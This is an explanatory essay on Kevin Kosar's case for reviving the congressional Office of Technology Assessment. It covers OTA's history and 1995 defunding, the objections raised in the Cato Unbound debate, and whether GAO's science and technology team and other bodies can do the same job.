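# Kevin Kosar's campaign to revive the congressional Office of Technology Assessment

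## What the Office of Technology Assessment did and why Congress closed it

Kevin Kosar is a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, where he studies Congress, American politics and the Postal Service, according to his witness biography for the Committee on House Administration (2024). He spent more than ten years at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes background reports for members of Congress. In 2014 he moved to another think tank, the R Street Institute, whose announcement, *R Street welcomes Kevin Kosar as senior fellow and governance project director* (2014), promised work on government "from a conservative point of view". Since *Bring in the Nerds* (2018), which he wrote with Zach Graves, he has argued that Congress should revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The OTA was Congress's own agency for studying the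 likely effects of new technologies, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Kosar wants resident experts to do deep research for legislators again, but in *Congress's Tech Policy Knowledge Gap*, a 2019 essay for the website Cato Unbound, he left open whether Congress needs the old office or a modified one.

OTA was one of four support agencies, which are nonpartisan and give expert help to Congress rather than the president. CRS, which dates from 1914, is part of the Library of Congress and answers members' questions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), called the General Accounting Office until 2004, has audited federal spending and programmes since 1921. The Congressional Budget Office, the youngest of the four, analyses budgets and the cost of bills.

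Congress created OTA because its members were tired of depending on the executive branch. In the 1960s they had to vote on space, weapons and energy programmes largely on the word of the agencies that wanted the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes George Miller, the chairman of the House science committee, who complained at a 1963 hearing, "We have to take a great deal on faith." The Technology Assessment Act became law in October 1972 and gave OTA the job of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The office started work in January 1974.

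### One study from request to release

In its last year OTA finished a report called *Advanced Automotive Technology: Visions of a Super-Efficient Family Car*. Four committees had asked for it, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996): the House committees on Commerce and on Science, and the Senate committees on Energy and Natural Resources and on Governmental Affairs. Under the 1972 act, an ordinary member could not order a study. A committee chair could, acting alone or on behalf of the ranking minority member (the senior member of the other party) or a majority of the committee. OTA's board could also start a study, as could its director after consulting the board. In practice, most requests came from the chair and the ranking member together.

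OTA's staff screened each request to check that they had people available, that they could say something useful, and that interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. The director then put a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which decided whether to go ahead. The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, plus the director as a nonvoting member. Neither party could therefore approve a study without at least one vote from the other.

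OTA then recruited a seventeen-person advisory panel for the car study, with Don Kash, a professor of public policy at George Mason University, as chair. The panel included people from General Motors, Ford, Volkswagen, Toyota, U.S. Steel, the United Auto Workers, California's air-pollution regulator and the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group. *The OTA Legacy*, the office's archive of its work, explains that panels met two or three times during a study to suggest approaches and criticise drafts, but that staff did not try to bring members to a consensus and OTA alone was responsible for the conclusions.

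A typical assessment took one to two years. Between panel meetings, the staff gathered data, visited sites, ran workshops and hired contractors for particular analyses. They wrote a draft, sent it to reviewers inside and outside the office, and revised it for the director. The board had to authorise its release. The committees that had asked for the study then received the full report, every member of Congress received a summary, and the public could buy a copy from the Government Printing Office.

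OTA's reports set out policy options and the case for and against them, but OTA deliberately did not pick one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service that many members of Congress "do not want to be told what to do". He contrasted OTA with the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, whose panels generally try to agree on a recommendation.

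The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was small, though figures for its size range from 120 to more than 200. Kosar's 2019 essay gives 120 employees, and the 2018 paper gives 140. From 1985 Congress capped permanent staff at 143, the number also given in a closing notice from the Office of Technology Assessment (1996). OTA's final annual report reprints a tribute to "more than 200" people by Representative Amo Houghton, the Republican who led the board in 1995. That total makes sense only if it includes temporary staff and contractors. The best figures are therefore 143 for permanent posts and about 200 for everyone who worked there. The higher number probably better reflects how OTA operated, since it hired about 40 per cent of its researchers temporarily for particular studies and drew on nearly 5,000 outside panellists and workshop participants a year.

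### The record

OTA published nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents (its archive on CD-ROM holds 755). Their many subjects included acid rain, nuclear waste, police body armour, computers in schools and cholesterol screening for the elderly. Staff also testified and gave briefings, and at the busiest times they appeared before committees more than once a week.

OTA's defenders credited it with large savings. Representative James Walsh said an OTA study had saved $368 million on a computer purchase by the Social Security Administration. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, repeated that figure and credited the agency's warnings about the federal Synthetic Fuels Corporation with saving another $60 billion. Both men were trying to save the agency in 1995, and decisions to cancel spending depend on many things besides a report, so the sums are better evidence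 of OTA's influence than of the money it saved. Vary Coates, a former OTA analyst, made a more modest claim in The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, that a report occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact.

### The charge of bias

OTA had a bad start. Erica Goldman, who read through its archive for the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), recounts that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, of taking the agency over. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. In response, the board stopped taking part in hiring and in the selection of advisory panels. John Gibbons took over as director in 1979 and tried hard to keep the office clear of party fights.

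Still, the reputation persisted. In *Fat City*, a 1980 book on government waste, the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that OTA concentrated on Kennedy's interests and reached Kennedy's conclusions. After Republicans won the Senate that November, Mack Mattingly, a new Republican senator, tried to remove OTA's funding, but other Republicans stopped him.

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In April 1984 OTA published a background paper, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, about the beam weapons such a shield might use. David Kramer recalls in *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (Physics Today, 2020) that OTA's work on the plan was sceptical, particularly about Excalibur, a proposed X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the background paper,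 but OTA refused.

That November the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a critique accusing OTA of disclosing highly sensitive information. It also accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting Reagan's plan ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the accuracy of OTA's paper. Gibbons had three outside analysts review it. They praised it and advised him to let it stand, but Heritage replied that the reviewers were already unsympathetic to strategic defence. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican who otherwise supported OTA, criticised the paper harshly. By 1988 Senator Jesse Helms was calling OTA's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted".

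OTA's engineering judgment has held up well. Graves and Kosar, who are not hostile to Reagan's party, note that the system was not viable with 1980s technology. That does not answer the complaint about secrets or rule out bias. But Heritage's critique described OTA's quality controls as equal in care to those of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office, which makes deliberate slanting harder to believe. In 1995 Representative Curt Weldon, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, told colleagues that OTA's studies had supplied much of the case for adding $800 million to missile defence.

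OTA appeared to serve Democrats partly because only committee chairs could formally request a study. Democrats controlled the House from when OTA began work until 1995, so every House committee request in those years went in under a Democrat's name, even when a Republican had wanted the study. A board split evenly between the parties could only soften that impression.

### 1995

In November 1994 Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years. They had campaigned on the Contract with America, a platform of smaller government that included cuts to Congress itself, among them a third of all committee staff. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020) says that Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, was looking for an agency to close because cutting Congress first would give Republicans the moral authority for deeper cuts in the executive branch. It also lists resentment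 over missile defence and a belief that OTA's staff leaned left, but considers both much less important than the symbolic value of closing an agency.

The best evidence for that ranking comes from Heritage, the source of the 1984 attack. In April 1995, its representative David Mason testified to appropriators that OTA did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies, but he still wanted Congress to close it as an example. OTA was also the easiest agency to close, because it was a twentieth the size of GAO and closing it would not interrupt the daily help that members got from CRS.

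The public argument for closing OTA was that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds the legislative branch, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but said that CRS, GAO, the National Academies or private contractors could take over whatever was essential. His bill gave OTA no funding. Houghton proposed a compromise that would move OTA's work into CRS, cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million. House rules for the debate required him to find the money elsewhere in the bill, so he took it from the Library of Congress and promised to restore it later. The Librarian of Congress, James Billington, doubted that the promise would be kept and lobbied against the plan.

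The House first passed Houghton's amendment by a wide margin. Procedure called for a second vote, normally a formality, but the Republican whips told members to vote no. The presiding officer closed the voting with the amendment one vote behind, while two supporters were running down the aisle. After an uproar, the leadership allowed a third vote the next day, and the amendment passed comfortably. These details come from OTA's final annual report, which is hardly a neutral source and relies in part on members' accounts. The Congressional Research Service history records the amendment as having failed, but it also quotes the Senate Appropriations Committee's report on the bill, which confirms that the House adopted it.

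The Senate committee rejected the transfer, saying a merger would "substantially harm" CRS. Senator Ernest Hollings, a Democrat on OTA's board, proposed keeping OTA separate and funding it by cutting the other support agencies by one per cent. The Library objected to that too, and the Senate set the proposal aside. The vote did not split neatly along party lines. Republicans such as Hatch, Grassley and Ted Stevens spoke for OTA, while the Democrat Harry Reid called it "a luxury". Negotiators from the two chambers settled the matter on 27 July, the date given in Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. A last motion to fund OTA failed on a tied vote, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

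Closing OTA saved Congress about $22 million a year, though it saved less in the first year because winding up the office cost $3.6 million. OTA was the only support agency Congress closed, but the rest of the legislative branch shrank too. House committee staff fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,306 in 1996, and GAO's staff fell from 4,572 to 3,677.

Goldman instead thinks that OTA closed for lack of demand, because too few members ever used it. But Hollings told the Senate that OTA received far more requests than it could take on. The two accounts are compatible because committee chairs wanted more studies than OTA could produce, while most of the 535 members of Congress could not order one and had little to lose when the office shut.

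### A law without money

Congress closed OTA by refusing to fund it, but never repealed the 1972 act that authorized it, which is still part of the United States Code. An authorization permits a federal agency to exist and sets out its duties and powers, but the agency also needs an appropriation, which gives it money, usually for one year. Because OTA's authorization remains in force, Congress could reopen the office through an ordinary spending bill. Congressional leaders would then have to appoint a new board, and the board would have to appoint a new director and the public members of an advisory council. The reopened office would keep its 1972 design unless Congress amended the act, for instance to let ordinary members request studies.

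## Kosar's argument and the objections to it

The ease of reopening OTA through a spending bill is the last step of the argument that Graves and Kosar make in *Bring in the Nerds*, which they pitch mainly to conservatives. Kosar restated the case in June 2019 in the essay that opened a debate on Cato Unbound, which the libertarian Cato Institute publishes. Together the two works rest on five premises:

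1. Congress will legislate on technology whether or not its members understand it.
2. Members and their staff lack the expertise to do it well.
3. Lobbyists and executive agencies fill the gap with advice that serves their own interests.
4. An office inside Congress that could advise but not rule would improve decisions.
5. OTA is the easiest such office to create.

Kosar's first premise is aimed at libertarians, who might prefer to keep government out of technology altogether. He argues that government has always been involved in it. Early Congresses paid for lighthouses, and later ones used steamboats to carry the mail. The government funded the research behind rockets and nuclear energy, and voters now want it to act on drones and personal data. Nobody in the debate disputed this premise.

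### What members know and who tells them

Graves and Kosar support the second premise by describing who works in Congress. Most members come from law, business or banking, and parties give little weight to expertise when they assign committee seats. Roughly 40 per cent of congressional staff are under 24, and turnover is high. Half of staff work outside Washington, mostly on local matters. CRS has some science specialists, but too few to spend long on any one subject.

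The paper's title comes from a 2011 fight over online piracy. When the House Judiciary Committee met to amend the Stop Online Piracy Act, Representative Jason Chaffetz, a Utah Republican, complained that Congress was about to reconfigure the internet "without bringing in the nerds". The Senate was considering a similar bill, the PROTECT IP Act. Under the House bill, courts could have ordered internet providers to block foreign piracy sites by interfering with the domain name system, which converts web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines. Engineers were then introducing DNSSEC, a security system that adds digital signatures to those conversions so that computers can detect forgeries. A provider's block could look like a forgery to a computer using DNSSEC. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, warned that the House bill would undermine the "fragile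 consensus" that the government had built around the system.

This is good evidence for the second premise, since the sponsors had written a security problem into their bill and a committee member admitted that the committee lacked the knowledge it needed. It is weaker evidence for the third. Hollywood and the technology companies were on opposing sides, both with money at stake, and Congress had no adviser of its own to judge between them. But interested parties helped to stop the mistake as well as to cause it. Some of the warnings that reached Congress came from companies that stood to lose, and the bills failed after a public outcry and opposition from the Obama administration. The paper's encryption case ended similarly. In 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill to make companies hand over readable data under court order, security experts called it technically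 illiterate, and it never became law. Members of Congress drafted bad bills in both cases, but Congress did not pass a bad law because it lacked OTA in either one.

An argument about oversight supports the third premise better. Congress can hardly hold an agency to account for how it uses a technology if it relies on the agency's own assessment of that technology. The same complaint led to the creation of OTA, and it holds regardless of how the piracy bills turned out.

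Two writers thought the second premise was too broad. The Washington Examiner's *Restoring Congress's Brain* (2018), an opinion piece in favour of revival, described members and staff as deeply informed on the technical subjects they care most about, but Congress as weak on large, long-term questions such as gene editing or the private space industry. Will Rinehart, then at the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, made a related point in the Cato Unbound debate. The press had mocked senators for their questions to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, in 2018, but Rinehart noted that some were good, such as Senator Lindsey Graham's question about what equivalent product an unhappy user could switch to. He thought the real problem was powerful committees that do not specialise in technology. The piracy bill fits that narrower claim, because it went through the Judiciary Committee.

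### Bias and regulation

The fourth premise has drawn the most objections. Kosar's basic defence is that staff in a congressional office cannot vote or issue rules. Both works quote Tom Nichols, a professor who writes on expertise: "Experts advise. Elected leaders decide."

Some Republicans replied that OTA's advice had favoured Democrats, citing mainly the missile defence dispute. Graves and Kosar accept that some early criticism was fair, but answer that John Gibbons dismissed 15 per cent of the staff after he took over in 1979, and that 48 House Republicans defied their leaders in one of the 1995 votes to save OTA's work. They also propose letting minority leaders choose their own party's members of OTA's board. Under the 1972 act, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who normally both belong to the majority, appoint all twelve members, including the six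 from the minority party, so a majority could fill the minority's seats with mavericks.

That would fix a real defect at almost no cost, but committee chairs, who all belong to the majority, would still control most requests for studies. A permanent change to the board would also require amending the act, which is harder than adding money to a spending bill. Graves and Kosar suggest that the spending bill could include instructions for appointing the first board, but these would cover only the first round.

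The worry about regulation is harder to answer. Part of OTA's job was to set out what Congress could do about a technology, so reviving it might produce more laws. Graves and Kosar call this "a reasonable concern" in some ways. They grant that analysts' attitudes to risk and to markets will affect their conclusions, and that federal agencies may tend to drift left. They reply that well-informed members are less likely to panic about a new technology, and that OTA could also advise against harmful programmes, as it did with synthetic fuels. They add that OTA itself would be unlikely to become a regulator. It would sit inside Congress, and its subjects would range from energy to education, so no single industry could easily capture it.

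The Washington Examiner piece made a similar argument. It granted that critics were "not entirely wrongly" suspicious of a lean towards regulation in OTA's reports, but argued that a smarter Congress might intervene less clumsily or not at all. That is possible, but nobody in this debate counted whether OTA's studies had led to more laws or fewer. Graves and Kosar finally appeal to democracy, arguing that elected members have the right to use good advice to reach conclusions that free-market scholars dislike. This is fair, but it will not persuade someone who objects to the conclusions. The reply on bias largely succeeds, but the reply on regulation shows only that OTA's work could lead to either more regulation or less.

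### Would members use better advice?

In Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*, Rinehart pointed out an unstated assumption in Kosar's case, that members' offices would use technical knowledge once they had it. He doubted that they would, partly because he thought members' motives had changed since OTA's creation. In 1972 they wanted power against the White House as well as knowledge. Charles Mosher, a Republican, told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies' experts. In 2019 Rinehart saw little demand in Congress to take power back from the president.

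Rinehart developed the point in a second Cato Unbound essay, drawing on *The Public Congress* by the political scientists Gary Lee Malecha and Daniel Reagan. They found that round-the-clock news had turned congressional offices towards communication, in key ways at the expense of policy analysis. Rinehart's example was a hearing with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Republicans asked about bias against conservatives in search results and spent little time on data collection, which reporters took as a sign of ignorance. Rinehart thought the members asked about search results because they cared how they themselves appeared in them. If so, a briefing on how Google ranks pages would not have changed the hearing much. He called his points "arguments for ambivalence" and expected a revived OTA to make a marginal difference at best.

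Rinehart also thought that OTA had earned trust by staying out of controversy, but that this had left it with few members who would fight for it. He quoted the historian Gregory Kunkle, who wrote in 1995 that an office in this position "risks becoming invisible". A new OTA would face the same choice between taking sides and being ignored.

Kosar replied in *Making Sure Congress Isn't Outgunned*, published by Cato Unbound on 26 June 2019. He wrote that every support agency eventually annoys members because its job is to find inconvenient facts. GAO lost a quarter of its funding in the 1990s but survived. In his view, OTA died because Republicans saw it as a Democratic body. Its first director was a former Democratic congressman, and Edward Kennedy seemed too close to its leadership. He thought this stigma belonged to an era of long Democratic rule. Because majorities now change hands every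 few elections, he argued, a sensible director would keep both parties content, build ties with committees and help with Congress's daily work.

Kosar is probably right that a new director would have strong reasons to avoid favouring a party. His account of 1995 is less convincing, because even Graves later ranked suspected bias well below symbolism as a cause of the OTA's closure. More importantly, his reply is about whether a new OTA could survive, and it barely addresses Rinehart's question of whether members would want its work.

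Kosar later gave some evidence that supports Rinehart's side. In Statecraft's *How to Teach Congress to Do Its Job*, an interview from his years at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), he said that Congress now has many "show horses" who are "not really interested in research". He said committees had grown weaker and individual members were flooding CRS with small questions, often from constituents. But he also said that when the chair and the senior minority member are serious, a committee may work closely with CRS from the first study of a subject to the draft bill. So a revived OTA would have some users, probably the same kind of committee leaders who used the old one.

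Erica Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, suggests why that may not be enough. She blames OTA's closure on a lack of demand, which she explains using a test from David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard. They found that advice shapes decisions only when it is credible, legitimate and salient, which roughly means that people trust the evidence, think the process is fair and find the answer relevant to what they have to decide. Goldman thinks OTA was credible and legitimate but never salient. The few dozen committee leaders who were satisfied with its work could not carry a vote of the whole House on their own.

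Berin Szóka, who founded the technology think tank TechFreedom, wanted to go much further than Kosar. In his Cato Unbound essay he dismissed the $6 million then proposed for OTA as "scraps". The two agencies he dealt with most, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, had a combined budget 127 times larger. He estimated that fewer than ten subcommittee staff in each chamber oversaw each agency, and that these staff oversaw other agencies too. Szóka supported offices like OTA but cared more about the committee staff who do the work of legislating, and he wanted Congress to pay them enough to stay.

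This plan meets Rinehart's objection better than Kosar's does, since an expert who helps to write a bill does not have to wait for someone to request a study. Kosar agreed with most of it but asked whether Congress could keep technologists whom private companies would pay far more. He also warned that committee staff tend to leave early and have to support their party's agenda. Those are good reasons to want a neutral office as well as better committee staff, but not to put the office first.

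Szóka also predicted that the Supreme Court would make Congress write more precise laws. In 2024 the court ended Chevron deference, the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress therefore needs technical advice more than it did in 2019, though members may still not ask for it.

### What it would cost

The fifth premise depends partly on cost. Graves and Kosar note that OTA's last budget of $22 million would be about $35 million in 2017 dollars, which is small compared with the $555 million GAO received. They also cite a proposal by Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, to restart OTA with $2.5 million, which they calculate as 0.00006 per cent of a $4 trillion federal budget.

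The sum is right, but it would not have paid for the office they praise. The table compares the main figures with OTA's old budget, adjusted for inflation, and shows how many of OTA's 143 permanent posts each figure would fund at the old cost per post. The post counts are rough because OTA's budget also covered contractors and temporary staff.

| Amount | Year | Share of OTA's 1995 budget, after inflation | Permanent posts at the old cost |
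|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million (Takano's proposal) | 2016–2018 | 7% | 10 |
| $6 million (House request) | 2019 | 16% | 23 |
| $20 million (sought by supporters) | 2026 | 44% | 64 |
| $100 million (Graves's estimate) | 2026 | 222% | 318 |

Kosar acknowledged this in 2019, writing that $6 million would at most "turn the lights on" and pay for a few dozen staff. The last row comes from Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, which puts OTA's old budget at $45 million in 2026 dollars. Graves told the magazine that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. That is more than double the old budget after inflation, so he must expect a bigger office, more expensive staff or both. He also said that a new office would have to suit a Congress that relies less on its committees.

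Even $100 million would be trivial in the federal budget, but it would be a larger share of Congress's own budget and close to the total CRS received when Graves and Kosar wrote their paper. They suggest that Congress could move money from elsewhere in the legislative branch, but Amo Houghton tried that in 1995 and met opposition from the Librarian of Congress. They also argue that OTA would pay for itself by exposing waste, which rests on the same doubtful savings figures that its defenders used in 1995. Their reply on cost answers concerns about the national debt, but it is less persuasive to a member who would have to take the money from another support agency.

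A related objection is that reviving OTA would embarrass Republicans by undoing one of their victories. The reply to this is strong, since by 2018 fewer than a fifth of the members who had served in 1995 were still in Congress, and few voters have heard of OTA. Congress spending money on itself is a more lasting source of embarrassment. Kosar told Transformer in 2026 that voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more.

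### From long studies to quick answers

Kosar's idea of the office changed between 2018 and 2019. R Street's press release for Graves and Kosar's paper called reviving OTA the "only way" for Congress to keep up with debates about technology. In the paper, Graves and Kosar called it the easiest way. They wanted to bring back OTA's in-depth research, and the only change they proposed to its permanent design was a new method of choosing the board.

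By June 2019 Kosar was no longer sure that Congress needed the old design. In his Cato Unbound essay he noted that OTA had spent most of its effort on long studies and the rest on answering legislators' questions, and he suggested that a new office spend more of its effort on questions. It would keep a modest staff of scientists and technologists and connect them with experts around the world. If an intelligence agency claimed that a hostile country was turning a new toxin into a weapon, for example, the office could consult these experts and quickly brief members. The idea built on OTA's use of outside experts to gather knowledge that no single office could hold, which he and Graves had already admired.

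The new design addresses critics' complaint, recounted in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, that OTA was "frequently too slow to help Congress". It might also give more members a reason to use the office, something Goldman thinks OTA lacked. But Cash and Clark's group found that most efforts to improve one of their three qualities weaken the others. An answer produced in two days cannot go through the panels, outside reviews and repeated drafts that earned OTA its credibility.

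Kosar's own account of CRS raises another difficulty. He told Statecraft that CRS might be able to assemble a team on artificial intelligence, with specialists in technology and copyright, and send it to a member's office the same day. If so, Congress already has a quick-answer service, though a thinly staffed one, and long studies are the part of OTA's work that CRS would find hardest to supply. On that point, the 2018 version of the argument is stronger than the 2019 one.

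Kosar has published little on OTA since then. He joined AEI in September 2020, and his own list of his journalism, which runs to July 2026, has no title from those years that names the office. *Articles Chapters Etc*, his list of longer work, includes only the 2018 paper on the subject. In an April 2026 episode of the podcast *Understanding Congress*, he interviewed Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation about the nonprofit's proposal for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office.

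In the Transformer article, Kosar said that legislators need a "broker" to help them understand "what they're not being told", and he asked why Congress relied on technology companies for expertise it could hire itself. He said Congress can make its support agencies any size it likes but does not seem to want to.

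## Whether the Government Accountability Office can do the same job

Congress has expanded GAO's work on technology since Graves and Kosar wrote their paper. In January 2019 GAO launched a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA), which now has more than 100 staff and publishes technology assessments, the kind of study that OTA produced. Opponents of revival can point to this team as already doing OTA's work, whereas in 1995 Ron Packard could only suggest that GAO or some other body might take it over.

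Opponents of reviving OTA can also point to GAO's legal access to federal agencies' data, including classified material, which GAO's *Science and Technology* (2019), a summary of its testimony to the House science committee, emphasises. GAO already employs lawyers, economists and specialists in research methods, and it has review procedures that a new office would need years to develop. CRS answers quick questions, and the National Academies can call on the country's leading scientists. If Congress wants more technology assessments, it can give STAA more money without appointing a board or finding a director. A revived OTA would compete with STAA for the same specialists and small budget.

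### The 2018 reply

Graves and Kosar answered the charge of duplication by comparing what each body does. The Congressional Budget Office does not work on science policy. GAO's analysts are trained mainly for accountancy, legal analysis and field investigations. CRS also has to write bill summaries and legal opinions, and it rarely involves outsiders, to protect its confidential relationship with Congress. The National Academies are the most like OTA, since they use outside experts to write long assessments. But they are a private corporation that earns its money from contracts with government agencies, and they may not want to take orders from a board of legislators. Graves and Kosar added that Congress had few experts to spare, because CRS had 22 per cent fewer staff than in the late 1970s and GAO's headcount had fallen by 40 per cent.

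*The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019), a policy brief written at Harvard, describes the limits of two of these bodies, the National Academies and CRS. To get a study from the Academies, Congress has to require it by law and give a federal agency the money to pay for it, so it typically commissions no more than a few dozen in each two-year term. Because the Academies' panels seek consensus, they also tend to take on narrow questions that have an answer. CRS analysts work almost entirely from written sources, which is a poor way to study a technology that few people have written about yet.

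The reply was also right about GAO in 2018. GAO had been producing technology assessments since 2002, but its plan of April 2019 lists only 17 assessments and expert-forum reports up to March 2018, not counting a supplement and a shortened edition. OTA published nearly 750 documents of all kinds in about 21 years. GAO did much more work on science than those 17 reports, though how much depends on the definition. By its own count, it gave Congress nearly 200 products on science, technology and computing in fiscal year 2018, many of them audits. Tudor and Warner counted 14 reports explicitly on science and technology among GAO's 633 in 2018.

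### How GAO built its team

Congress first gave GAO $500,000 to try out technology assessment in fiscal year 2002. The first study was about using biometrics, physical features such as fingerprints, to identify people at the border. Graves and Schuman recount that outside evaluators thought GAO "did a very good job" but warned that its audit culture was very different from the one technology assessment needs. In 2004 Representatives Rush Holt and Amo Houghton proposed turning the trial into a formal centre inside GAO, with a board of legislators like OTA's. Their bill failed, but Congress made GAO's technology assessment work permanent in the 2008 spending law.

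The larger expansion came from the spending bill for 2019. In the conference report, which explains the final version agreed by the two chambers, negotiators encouraged GAO to reorganise its science work by creating "a new more prominent office", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What to expect from GAO's new science and tech team* (2019). GAO launched STAA on 29 January 2019 and announced that month that it planned to double its science and technology workforce over the next few years.

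According to the April plan, STAA started with the equivalent of 49 full-time staff, most of whom already worked elsewhere in GAO. GAO aimed for 70 by the end of the fiscal year and thought it might eventually need 100 to 140. It expected salaries and benefits to cost about $15 million in 2020. Besides long assessments, STAA would offer one- or two-page briefs, suggested questions for hearings, and informal advice at short notice. GAO had already given this kind of help to a House subcommittee preparing for a hearing on the opioid fentanyl.

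Much of STAA does work that OTA was not set up to do. One group audits federal science programmes, another checks agencies' cost estimates and schedules for large engineering projects, and a third develops new tools for auditors. Graves and Schuman wrote in January 2020 that technology assessment took a little less than half of STAA's resources. STAA has just over 100 staff, so if that is still true, about 50 of them do OTA's kind of work. OTA's permanent staff was roughly three times that size.

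### A GAO study and an OTA study

In March 2018, ten months before STAA launched, GAO published an assessment called *Artificial Intelligence: Emerging Opportunities, Challenges, and Implications*. The table compares that assessment and STAA's current rules with OTA's 1995 car study.

| | OTA's car study | GAO's technology assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Who can request one | Committee chairs, OTA's board or its director | Either chamber, a committee responsible for the subject, or GAO's head |
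| Who is in charge | A board of twelve legislators, six from each party | The comptroller general, whom the president appoints for 15 years with the Senate's consent |
| Outside experts | A 17-person panel, workshops, contractors and reviewers | A forum for the AI study; now interviews, meetings of one or two days, and reviewers |
| Time | Usually one to two years | Up to about two years |
| Policy options | Yes, without a recommendation | Not before STAA; since 2019, where GAO thinks them warranted |

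GAO's rules for requesting studies are better than OTA's were. GAO gives priority to party leaders and to the chairs and ranking minority members of committees and subcommittees, so a senior member of the minority can ask for a study in their own name. OTA might have avoided some of its reputation for serving Democrats if it had worked that way. Ordinary members have little chance of getting a full study under either system.

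GAO has also addressed one of its main weaknesses by deciding to add policy options to its technology assessments. Graves and Schuman valued OTA's analysis of such options and found it "noticeably absent" from GAO's assessments before STAA. GAO decided on this change after hearing from members, congressional staff and outside experts, and in December 2019 it published a handbook on designing assessments that include policy options.

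A typical OTA assessment cost $500,000 in direct expenses in the early 1990s, and neither agency is fast. A Senate aide working on facial recognition told Tudor and Warner that GAO had agreed to a study but would need at least six to eight months to find the staff, so the aide was doing their own research in the meantime.

The biggest remaining difference is whether members of Congress feel responsible for the work. A comptroller general with a 15-year term is well placed to resist pressure from party leaders, but Graves and Schuman worry that few members would feel that STAA is theirs. OTA's board gave it an advantage here, because its strongest Republican defenders were board members, though they could not save OTA in 1995.

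Graves and Schuman also doubt that GAO's preference for plain facts suits questions such as the ethics of gene editing, where the facts do not settle what Congress should do. Their doubt is plausible, but it is a prediction about how auditors will behave. Their main evidence is that GAO did little to develop technology assessment for many years, and GAO has since assigned far more people to the work.

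Kosar told Transformer in 2026 that STAA is "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement for OTA. He is right, though STAA is a much closer substitute than the small unit he and Graves dismissed in 2018. A coalition letter in November 2026 likewise said that GAO and CRS cannot fill the gap.

### The study that preferred existing agencies

In 2018 Congress told the Congressional Research Service (CRS) to commission an outside study of the scientific advice Congress receives, including whether it needed a separate new body. CRS chose the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises on how to run government. The academy published its report on 14 November 2019. *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019) reports that the academy's panel interviewed 127 people. Only 24 were current congressional staff, and only one was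 a sitting member of Congress, Bill Foster, a physicist who already supported OTA. Some staff replied that they were "simply too busy" to take part.

The panel found that members and staff wanted four kinds of help: quick answers, personal advice from experts, introductions to leading specialists and detailed reports. It recommended that CRS expand its quick answers and advice, and that GAO create a core team within STAA to work only on technology assessments and shorter reports. It also proposed a small new office under an eminent science and technology adviser, who would help committees hire their own specialists and commission studies of issues that might arise. A council including GAO and CRS would prevent duplicated work.

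The panel did not recommend reviving OTA. According to Thomas, it thought an office like OTA would be a strong source of advice but would be hard to establish and vulnerable to the politics that closed the original. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Academy said it had not evaluated reviving OTA, because Congress had been building up technology assessment at GAO since 2002. Both accounts can be true, since the panel could comment on OTA's political prospects without comparing its merits with STAA's. Without that comparison, opponents of revival cannot cite the study as evidence that GAO does the job better.

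Yuri Beckelman, deputy chief of staff to Representative Mark Takano, objected that it was not the Academy's job to decide "what Congress can defend". He said that an adviser would be much harder to defend than an OTA with a bipartisan board. Takano was leading the effort to revive OTA, but the point is reasonable, because a new adviser would start with no users and no board. Graves and Schuman complained that the panel had presumed that STAA would be Congress's main source of technology assessments, and had not addressed how to divide the money.

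The panel's argument that Congress struggles to absorb advice is better supported. Its difficulty in getting interviews is some evidence for this, since staff with no time to discuss scientific advice probably have little time to read a long report.

### Two other designs

Tudor and Warner had reached a similar diagnosis five months earlier. They argued that Congress mainly lacks "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They interviewed more than 40 people, most of whom worked or had worked in Congress, and divided policymaking into 32 tasks. They judged that 17 of these involved scientific or technical expertise and were done badly or only sometimes done well. One aide said that trying to learn about an emerging technology on top of his normal work, so that his boss could become an expert on it, "took too much from me."

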